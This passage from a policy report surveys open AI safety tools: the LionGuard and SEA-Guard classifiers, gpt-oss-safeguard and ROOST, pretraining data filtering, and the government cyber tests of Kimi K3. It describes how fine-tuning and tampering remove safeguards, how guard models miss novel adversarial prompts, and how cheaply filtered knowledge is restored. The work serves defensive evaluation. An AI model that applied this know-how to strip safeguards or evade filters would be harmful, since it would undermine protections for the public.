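The Singaporean government is LionGuard's main known user. GovTech runs LionGuard 2 on AI Guardian, its platform of safety tools for public-sector developers, according to Thian's *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*. Agencies get it through a service called Sentinel, which GovTech first opened as a closed trial for public officers and government applications. Companies can't use Sentinel, so they have to run the classifier themselves. GovTech doesn't seem to have said how many government applications use LionGuard or how many messages it blocks.

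Few people download the public copies. The June figures below come from GovTech Singapore's Hugging Face page, and the August figures come from its *LionGuard 2* collection there.

| Version | Downloads in the month to mid-June 2026 | Downloads in the month to late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 236 | 100 |
| LionGuard 2 lite | 29 | 49 |
| LionGuard 2.1 | 3 | 32 |

These counts leave out use through AI Guardian, but they suggest that few outside developers were trying the classifier, and that even fewer chose the version that doesn't rely on an outside company. The main public copy of RabakBench had 75 downloads in the June period, according to GovTech Singapore. SEA-Guard's 12-billion-parameter model had 215 downloads in one month of 2026, excluding other model sizes and people who use AI Singapore's hosted version.

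GovTech's responsible AI team maintains LionGuard and, as of late August 2026, had last updated all three public versions on 18 November 2025. Tan and colleagues planned to monitor the classifier through AI Guardian and retrain it as local needs changed. GovTech may have done so for government users without publishing the new weights, in which case outsiders have an older filter than the agencies do. The nine months since the last public update matter because LionGuard's main advantage is that it recognizes current slang.

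AI Singapore's products team maintains SEA-Guard, and the model card for the largest version is dated 4 February 2026. The National Research Foundation funds SEA-Guard, with support from IMDA. The wider SEA-LION project is part of a S$70 million national programme (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*), but no separate figure for the guard models is public. AI Singapore advises users to have people check SEA-Guard's classifications and, in its terms, disclaims liability for damage from using the weights.

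## gpt-oss-safeguard and ROOST, the company and non-profit alternative

A company that uses LionGuard has to accept Singapore's definitions of harm or retrain the classifier. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard model that instead takes its definitions from a policy the company writes in ordinary language. The model reads the policy each time it checks a message. OpenAI worked on the release with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit launched in February 2025 that distributes free safety software and is funded by companies and foundations.

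### A written policy instead of fixed categories

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers train a conventional classifier on thousands of examples labeled safe or unsafe, and it learns a pattern that separates them. The classifier isn't given the rules themselves, so developers have to retrain it when they change one. gpt-oss-safeguard takes both a policy and the text to check as inputs, then writes out its reasoning and gives a label. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and a review site could use it to screen out fake reviews, which are categories that few general guard models include.

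OpenAI first developed the method for its own products, in a tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained the tool with rewards for matching human experts' judgements. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard have an Apache 2.0 licence, so unlike LionGuard 2 they are clearly open to commercial use. The larger model has 117 billion parameters but fits on a single H100, a data-centre GPU, according to Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The smaller has 21 billion and needs at least 12 gigabytes of memory, according to LM Studio's *gpt-oss-safeguard*. The bank could therefore run either model itself and keep customers' messages in house.

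### One policy and one message

Suppose the bank wants to stop its chatbot from helping people get into other customers' accounts. Its policy might begin with an instruction to label each message "violates" or "allowed" and give a reason, then define the two labels. A message violates the policy if it asks for help getting into someone else's account. It is allowed if it asks about official ways to act for another customer, such as a power of attorney.

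A customer asks the bank's chatbot how to reset their mother's password so that they can pay her gas bill while she is in hospital. The bank's software sends the policy and the message to gpt-oss-safeguard. The model might reason that the account belongs to the mother, that the customer wants her password rather than an official route, and that nothing suggests the bank has authorised this. It returns "violates", and the bank's software makes the chatbot decline.

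That label follows the policy, but the customer still needs help. The bank's staff can add a third label, "redirect", for people who seem to be helping a relative, and have the chatbot explain how to get authorised access. The new rule applies from the next message, without retraining.

The written reasoning helps staff find badly worded rules, but it isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its label. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

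### OpenAI's accuracy figures

In its main test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model applied every policy to the text correctly. OpenAI also calculated F1 scores on two public datasets, its own 2022 moderation set and ToxicChat, which contains real questions to a chatbot.

| Model | All policies correct | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
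|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The model could score 46.3% and still get most individual decisions right. With five policies, for example, a model that applied each one correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the actual number of policies.

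The fine-tuning clearly helped, since both sizes beat the gpt-oss models they came from by more than 11 points. The lead over GPT-5 is less certain because it is only 3.1 points and OpenAI doesn't say how many texts it tested. With 1,000 texts, each score would have a margin of error of about three points. GPT-5 also did slightly better on ToxicChat. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard did about as well as the larger one on both public datasets, so the bank should probably try it first.

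OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. It also says the model is slow and expensive to run on everything a platform receives, because it writes out its reasoning before each decision. For some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning.

OpenAI saves compute by having small classifiers select the content that Safety Reasoner checks. If gpt-oss-safeguard wrote 300 tokens per decision, checking a million of the bank's prompts would take 300 million tokens. If a small filter passed on only 10,890 suspicious prompts, as in the earlier example, the total would fall to about 3.3 million. But gpt-oss-safeguard would not check the 100 harmful prompts that the filter missed, so the filter has to be set to catch nearly all harmful prompts, even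 if it raises more false alarms.

OpenAI tested the models in 14 languages, including Japanese, Chinese and Indonesian but not Malay or Tamil. The tests used general-knowledge questions in a chat, so they give little indication of whether gpt-oss-safeguard can recognise abuse in any of those languages, let alone in Singlish.

### Policies with exceptions

An independent test suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard applies simple rules much better than complicated ones. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to write 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The first policy has about 16 separate rules. The second adds exceptions that cancel a rule and conditions that make one stricter, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third has a similar structure but uses invented concepts that the model being tested has to learn from the policy. The model has to list exactly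 the rules that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

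When gpt-oss-safeguard was given the whole policy, exceptions and conditions cut its score from 38.6% to 2.0%. The score recovered to 42.3% when the model judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already selected. The bank could do the same by running several short policies, though each extra run takes time and money.

GPT-5.5 is newer than the GPT-5 in OpenAI's test, so its lead doesn't contradict OpenAI's result. Because AI models wrote the test material, it may differ from real policies and conversations. Human experts checked a sample and agreed with more than 90% of the labels.

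Public bodies could publish policies as well as classifiers. For example, GovTech could turn LionGuard's definitions into a written policy that any such model could read, and update it without training a model. These results suggest that legal rules with many exceptions would be hard to supply this way.

### Other open guard models

Most of the other large companies' guard models have fixed categories. In September, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compared 15 guards, including the Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba versions listed here, so those versions were probably still current then. The Google and IBM versions listed are the ones researchers tested in late 2025.

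| Guard model | Maintainer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2, 9 or 27 billion |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | IBM | 8 billion |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | Nvidia | 8 billion |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion |

The model a guard is built on seems to affect how well it detects unsafe content. *TRACE* (2026) found that guards based on Alibaba's Qwen models generally did better than guards of similar size based on Llama, Mistral or Gemma.

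Guard models increasingly apply a policy supplied by the user. In August 2026, Ponak wrote in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that the vast majority of open safety models released that year did this. Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, is a 3-billion-parameter model that checks text and images and has an Apache 2.0 licence. Users write each rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes violence, and the model gives the probability of "yes". It doesn't write out its reasoning, which makes it cheaper to run on every message but means staff can't see why it flagged one.

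Ponak also explains why such models are hard to evaluate. A guard may score well because the tester's rules happen to match what it learned in training, then fail when a company's rules differ. The bank should therefore include some of its more unusual rules in any trial.

### Results on unfamiliar prompts

Good scores on public benchmarks may not carry over to new prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models from Meta, Google, IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba and the research institute Allen AI, but not gpt-oss-safeguard. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it got 91.0% of the public prompts right and only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, at 6.5 percentage points.

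These drops are hard to compare because about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that let everything through would score 38% on the first set and 7% on the second. But this difference can't explain most of Qwen3Guard's drop, because its scores imply that it caught at least 85% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

Young suspects that the guards were trained on the public prompts. That is plausible, but many of the new prompts were also designed to be hard to recognise as harmful, which could lower the score of even a guard that had never been trained on the benchmarks. The study can't fully separate the two explanations.

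A small drop doesn't make a guard good either, since one that catches half of everything has no drop. Granite Guardian 3.2 and Nvidia's guard also sometimes produced harmful content instead of a label. The bank should make sure that customers never see a guard's raw output, and should test any guard on unpublished messages that the bank wrote itself.

### ROOST

ROOST started at the Paris AI Action Summit with $28 million, according to its president, François, in *Launching ROOST*. The founding companies were Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox, alongside philanthropic partners such as the Knight Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

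Most of ROOST's own work concerns what happens around a classifier. Its two main projects both began as private software:

- Osprey is a rules engine that Discord built and donated. It looks for patterns of abuse in what accounts do, such as many new accounts posting the same link.
- Coop is a review console that ROOST acquired from a company called Cove. It puts flagged content in a queue, gives human reviewers the context, and records their decisions.

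The bank could use Coop to have staff check flagged messages before it freezes anyone's account.

ROOST distributes other organisations' detection models rather than building its own. It does this through its Model Community, which began with gpt-oss-safeguard and later added models from Mistral, Roblox and others. Members also share written policies, which partly addresses an early concern in Tech Policy Press' *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* that platforms would have to develop and maintain their own rules.

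In March 2026 OpenAI released through the community six policies for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) calls them a starting point, not a guarantee of safety. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a second version of gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Who runs ROOST

ROOST's board appoints a technical committee to guide the direction of its projects. Committee members serve for 18 months, according to Shen's *Introducing ROOST's Roadmap & Inaugural Technical Design Committee*. ROOST's *Meet Our Team* lists committee members from Roblox, OpenAI and GitHub. Discord's chief legal officer co-chairs the board, which also includes a child-safety leader from Google.

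This gives ROOST access to people who have run safety systems for very large platforms. But OpenAI helped found ROOST, supplied its first model and has an employee on its technical committee, so ROOST's praise for gpt-oss-safeguard isn't independent evidence. The open-source licences limit the companies' control, because anyone who dislikes a project's direction can copy the code and develop it separately.

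ROOST has few staff. It says in its roadmap that, as of May 2026, it had received many outside contributions but hadn't yet hired any full-time engineers for its development team. Like Inspect Evals, it therefore depends on outside engineers, though its budget is much larger.

### What is missing for child safety

Platforms can already find known child sexual abuse material by hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of illegal files. Coop connects to Meta's open-source hash-matching tool. A newly made image isn't on any list, so platforms need a classifier to find it. Shen reports "repeated pleas" from users for a classifier with an open licence. ROOST calls the need urgent but isn't building such a classifier.

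This is probably difficult partly because almost no one can legally hold the training images. A government could authorise a trusted laboratory to use them, so a public body may be better placed than a company or charity to fill this gap. It would still have to consider whether offenders could use a published classifier to test which images it fails to detect.

On 10 November 2026, ROOST announced research into how accurate existing detection tools are, which should lead to a practical guide for evaluating them. ROOST describes the research as independent, although Rebecca Portnoff, who leads it, sits on ROOST's technical committee.

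Coop also makes it easier to report abuse. In 2024, more than 8% of the technology industry's reports to America's National Center for Missing & Exploited Children had too little information to show where the offence took place or which police force should handle it. ROOST worked with the centre on the details that Coop's reports should include. In May 2026, Coop did not yet support the format used by hotlines in other countries, but this was on the roadmap.

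### Adoption and public money

Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use Osprey, according to ROOST's *Safety for Everyone*. Shen wrote in late 2025 that it handled hundreds of millions of events a day at organisations like Bluesky, but a 2026 post by ROOST puts the total at more than 50 million.

Coop reached version 1.0 in June 2026. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* names one user, the messaging platform Kyodo, whose chief executive credits Coop with improving child safety. A second company, which has tens of millions of users, estimates that running Coop in-house has cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%. ROOST doesn't name this company or say whether the estimate includes the cost of staff to run the software.

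Evidence that anyone relies on gpt-oss-safeguard is weaker. Hugging Face recorded 5,595 downloads of the larger version in the month to late August 2026, compared with 100 for LionGuard 2. That count excludes the smaller version and people who get the model elsewhere, such as through Groq, Microsoft's model catalogue or LM Studio. Developers tried the model at a 2026 child-safety hackathon, according to Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026*, but no company appears to have described using it in a live product.

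No government is among ROOST's founding funders, although François credits President Macron's team with making ROOST a key outcome of the summit. The partners shown on ROOST's home page include no British, Japanese or Singaporean public body.

The closest link to public money is Mila, a Canadian research institute that the governments of Canada and Quebec support. Mila (2026) announced in June that it would develop open-source safety tools with ROOST, starting with protection for young people who talk to chatbots. Canadian and French ministers welcomed the agreement. By August, the Model Community included Mila's guard model for suicide prevention. The bank could use this model to help catch serious self-harm messages that LionGuard 2 may miss.

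## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

In data filtering, the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before training starts, so the model never learns much about it. Guard models and refusal training leave a model's knowledge in place, so anyone who removes these safeguards can use it.

The main public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. Its filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added afterwards. Studies from 2026 suggest this advantage depends heavily on the model, the subject and the test.

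### How the filter works

Language models learn most of what they know during pretraining, the first stage of training on a large amount of text. O'Brien and colleagues used 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material. They tried to remove documents on "biothreat proxy" subjects, which are areas of biology related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves.

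The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms. To make the list, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, pick out keywords from 15,231 papers on the target subjects, then dropped terms that were too common in general biology. A simple text search checks every document for the listed terms. About 92% of the web documents contain fewer than two of them and go into the training set without further checks.

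A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then estimates the probability that each document in the other 8% covers a target subject. The filter removes documents whose probability is above a threshold. For example, a newspaper article about a vaccine trial might mention coronaviruses and the interferon response, which are both on the list. The search would flag the article, but the classifier might score it below the threshold, so it would stay in the training data.

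The amount of harmless text the filter removes depends on the threshold. In most versions, the researchers removed any document with more than about a 1% probability of being relevant, because they preferred losing harmless documents to missing relevant ones. When they raised the threshold to 50%, the filter removed only 0.9% of the web documents.

A "strong" version of the filter skips the classifier and deletes everything the search flags. In a set of test documents, the search terms caught 98% of those on target subjects, but more than half of the documents they flagged were harmless. The harmless share is probably higher on the web, where the target subjects are much rarer. The search terms include ordinary ones such as "bioinformatics", so the strong filter removes a lot of useful science.

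The full two-stage filtering process increased the computation needed to train a model by 0.83%. About 70% of that increase came from building the filter, mostly from using Llama to write and label examples. A developer who received a finished filter would therefore need only about 0.25% more computation.

Filtering took a larger share of machine time. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Training one of the models would take roughly 26,000 GPU-hours if the chips ran at a third of their top speed, which is fairly typical. Filtering therefore used about a tenth as many GPU-hours as training one model, although a developer can use the same filtered text for several models.

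### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text. They tested them with the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. A model can get 46% of these right just by picking the longest answer, so the researchers made two harder versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

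| Filter used | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list for the web text, both stages for the specialist text | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the filtered models rated each answer separately, they did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they beat chance by 9 or 10 points, at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. Some of this may be skill at multiple-choice tests, but the result doesn't show that filtering removed all of the dangerous knowledge.

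General ability is the average score on four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, and filtering changed it by less than two points. The apparent improvement in the third row comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, so it isn't good evidence that filtering makes models better. These averages are also a weak measure of specialist medical knowledge, so a hospital that wanted to build on a filtered model would have to check that separately.

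### How much retraining they withstood

Someone with the weights can try to teach the model the knowledge that was filtered out. To simulate this, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about the target subjects, for about 10,000 steps. For comparison, they did the same to models protected by circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

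Filtering and defences added after training performed about equally well before retraining, but filtering withstood far more retraining. The UK AI Security Institute describes it as "over 10x more effective" than defences added after training. That figure compares the amount of retraining each withstood, which was up to 10,000 steps for the filtered models and several hundred at most for earlier defences. It doesn't mean that a filtered model gives a tenth as many harmful answers or poses a tenth of the risk.

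Filtering also held up better when the retraining had no harmful purpose. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more knowledge of the target subjects than before. A company like the bank might fine-tune a downloaded model on its own customer service records. Doing so could accidentally weaken a safeguard added after the initial training, such as circuit breaking, but it wouldn't undo the filtering, because the records contain no virology for the model to learn.

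A follow-up from UK AISI and Oxford, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing for a 10,000-step retraining run would cost an attacker about $50. The developer's computing cost for training the original model would be around $100,000, about 2,000 times as much, based on the estimate above and a price of $4 per GPU-hour.

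O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a bigger obstacle than computing. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and experts might find it even harder to assemble truly dangerous material. This is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how good the data has to be. The papers they used for retraining came from PubMed, a public database, so most of the work in this case was choosing them.

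The University of Oxford (2025) announced the study with a much stronger claim than the paper makes. It quoted Casper, then at UK AISI, as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper claims only substantial resistance up to a stated amount of retraining.

Still, the results for safeguards added after training are worse. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered 21 open-weight models and weakened the safety of all of them, including five with extra defences. The study concerned refusals, so it doesn't show how well filtering withstands such changes.

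### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. A model that can search the web could find such text on its own.

Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with the model's use of the material, wherever it comes from. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But none of the defences, alone or together, stopped someone who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text.

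The paper points out that a person who can find the right document could read it directly, so the model may add little. That seems right when the answer is in a single abstract. It is less convincing for a capable model that can combine many papers, explain them to a novice and suggest what to do when an experiment fails, none of which the test measured.

The researchers also tried to do more than withhold knowledge by adding documents with false biology to the last part of training. The filtered models then learned the real subject slightly more slowly during retraining, but their test scores often went up. The researchers suspect that even false documents made the models more familiar with biology, which helped them guess.

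### Larger models and later studies

The Deep Ignorance models, with 6.9 billion parameters, were small by current standards and weak even for their size. There is reason to think that filtering affects larger models more. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from short quotations in English web pages.

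The largest model trained with this finer filter predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model that used about 1/7,000 of the training compute. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

These figures describe how much filtering removes. The 2026 evidence on whether the loss lasts is less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text and help biologists predict how proteins behave. The team removed viral proteins from the training data for models of up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, especially the larger models, and left them about as good at most other tasks.

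Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. But most of the relevant protein data is public, so obtaining it is not the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues relied on.

Fine-tuning overcame filtering even sooner in a study at EPFL, a Swiss university. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data for a model with about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel, the model could predict such papers as well as one trained on unfiltered data. It may not have regained all the missing knowledge, since a model can probably learn a field's vocabulary and style before it learns many facts. Still, the result shows that the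 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* is specific to the models and test used.

Glarou and Jaggi's own method did much better. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. Undoing this took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone. The model's general performance barely changed, although it lost somewhat more biology knowledge than with filtering alone. The advantage over filtering grew with model size, starting at three times in the smallest model. Nobody appears to have tried the method on a model large enough to be useful in a product.

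| Study | Largest model | Subject removed | Retraining that undid the filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biothreat proxy subjects | Up to 305 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Less than $80 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | About 100,000 tokens |

The three studies define recovery differently, so the last column isn't a ranking.

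In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, another team (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) retested the Deep Ignorance models and found that the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one can disappear under some conditions. Their test was short, at under 300 steps with three repeats. They say that filtering can still be useful, but they object to treating the absence of information as a guarantee that retraining will be slow.

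### Which harms filtering suits

Filtering seems to work best on subjects that depend on specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns specialist science from a small part of its training data, so removing that part leaves a gap in its knowledge. A model can pick up toxic language or a willingness to help with crime almost anywhere in its data, because neither requires rare facts. Earlier researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, possibly because a model has to recognise abuse to avoid it.

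The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filtering therefore cannot replace refusal training such as AnswerCarefully or SEA-LION SECURE. The two can work together, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out because much of what an attacker needs to know about software flaws is also what a programmer needs to fix them. A developer that removed it could end up with a worse coding model. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. It matters because hacking is the area where UK AISI has measured how closely open-weight models follow the best closed ones.

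Casper and colleagues also report that filtering didn't help when researchers applied a version of it to gpt-oss. They suspect that results depend on the filter's details, but developers rarely publish enough of those details for a proper comparison.

### Why only the developer can use it

A public body can publish a word list, a classifier or a complete recipe for filtering, but it can't apply any of them to a model that already exists. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the effects of filtering last because it happens before the weights exist.

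This makes a filter different from the other public tools. The bank can fine-tune a downloaded model on extra refusal examples or put LionGuard in front of it. To use a training-data filter, it would have to pretrain its own model, and pretraining a competitive one costs far more than a customer chatbot is worth. A safety institute that finds dangerous knowledge in a released model cannot filter it out either, but it can recommend filtering the training data for the next version.

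Developers have reasons to hesitate to use even a free filter. The filter may remove useful science along with the dangerous material, and developers may not find out until the end of a long training run, when the only complete remedy is to start again. They would also have to adapt the filter. The Deep Ignorance word list is in English, for instance, so a Chinese developer would need to build and test a Chinese one.

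Filtering one company's model protects the public less if another company releases an equally capable model without filtering, because a person looking for dangerous help can download the unfiltered one. A public filter would therefore do the most good if the developers of all the strongest open-weight models used it, but a public body cannot directly bring that about by publishing code.

### What the researchers released

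O'Brien and colleagues published their code for filtering and testing, their training text, and 18 models. One model is the unfiltered baseline, and the others have various combinations of filters and later safeguards. They also published many snapshots from partway through training, so other researchers can study when a model learns something. As a precaution, they did not publish the documents that the filter removed.

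EleutherAI hosts the models and code and answers questions in a public chat channel, according to EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman had the original idea, the cloud company CoreWeave donated computing for the filters, and UK AISI, a government body, contributed several researchers, including one of the two lead authors. The retraining experiments ran on Isambard, the publicly funded British computing cluster.

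There doesn't appear to be a plan for updating the filter, and a list of technical terms will miss new ones as the science advances. This matters less for a research release than for a product. The models are too weak to build products on, but they are useful for research. For example, outside researchers used them to challenge the original result in a study by Rosati and colleagues.

### Developers that report filtering

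Rathi and Radford say that most leading AI companies do some basic filtering for safety. What the companies disclose is usually brief.

| Developer or model | What is known about the filtering |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | They report work on filtering some harmful content, but not how well it works |
| Beam | Its developers filtered out sexually explicit content and sensitive personal data |
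| Evo 2, a model of DNA | The training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| ESM3-open, a protein model | The training data excludes a large set of viral proteins |

The entries for the large companies come from UK AISI, and those for the two biology models from Maiwald and colleagues. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says filters aimed at individual harms will come in future training. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it filters its data for safety even if it has removed nothing about biological weapons.

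O'Brien and colleagues found that none of several leading developers had, by mid-2025, given precise details of what they had filtered out, how much, or how they had checked the result. The developers of the biology models are more specific about what they left out, probably because a family of viruses is easier to define than a dangerous web page. None of these accounts shows that a developer has used the Deep Ignorance filter on a model it released for general use.

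## Government tests of Kimi K3 and the American position on open weights

Governments can test a finished model and publish the results, though they can't filter its training data. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and reported on it days before its developer planned to release the weights. Twelve days after the report, the White House showed AI companies a voluntary framework for pre-release testing that leaves out open-weight models.

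### What the institutes tested

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, made K3 available on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights would need at least four nodes of Isambard-AI. Very few people could therefore run K3 on their own hardware, though others could rent enough to run it.

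*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July 2026. It covers only hacking, and only some of the institutes' hacking tests, because of the way K3 was hosted at the time. The first test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. The second is The Last Ones, the simulated company network that UK AISI had already used to test other open-weight models.

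The institutes compared K3 with GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, and with the average of the leading American closed models. The ExploitBench percentages in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken to the most serious level of attack | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
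| Average step reached on the 32-step network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, and the other nine reached about step 15 on average. The two best closed models completed it six and seven times out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They add that the simulated network has no active defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains an attack route that its designers put there on purpose.

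### How certain the results are

The gap between K3 and the American models is too large to be chance. With 41 tasks, the margin of error on K3's ExploitBench score is at most about 14 points, and the gap is 44 points. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is only about 8 points, which would be weak evidence by itself, but K3 also got further on the network. K3's one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

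CAISI also places models on a scale of overall hacking ability, which it estimates from many tasks of differing difficulty. A rise of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = 10 \times \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

A model with a 20% chance of solving a task would therefore have a 71% chance after gaining 400 points. The Decoder describes this as a tenfold rise in probability, but that would give an impossible 200%. K3's position on the scale is less certain than the other models' because CAISI estimated it from ExploitBench alone. All 41 ExploitBench tasks concern one piece of software, so a model that was weak on browsers would look weak overall.

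The assessment doesn't name the leading American models, as Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Outsiders therefore can't work out how many months K3 is behind them. An estimate of that kind was the most useful part of UK AISI's earlier study. Before the joint assessment, UK AISI said it would test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public.

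### Capability more than safeguards

The institutes mainly measured what K3 can do. Their only finding about its safeguards was that the safeguards never stopped K3 from attempting a hacking task. They published no refusal rate and no results for requests about other subjects, such as weapons or self-harm. They also didn't report fine-tuning K3 to see what an attacker could add, and they couldn't have fine-tuned the weights before Moonshot released them.

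The tests ran the American models with their external safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide their abilities. This is the right way to compare capability, but the public can't use those models in that form. Someone planning an attack could use K3, which complies, or a stronger American model whose filters may block the request. K3 could be more useful to that person despite scoring less than half as much. The assessment can't show whether it would be, because it has no scores for the American models with their safeguards on.

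The Decoder suggests that American safeguards may explain K3's low scores. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model by training K3 on its outputs. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of hacking for K3 to learn from. The test results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if Moonshot had put more effort into other skills.

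### CAISI's earlier tests of Chinese models

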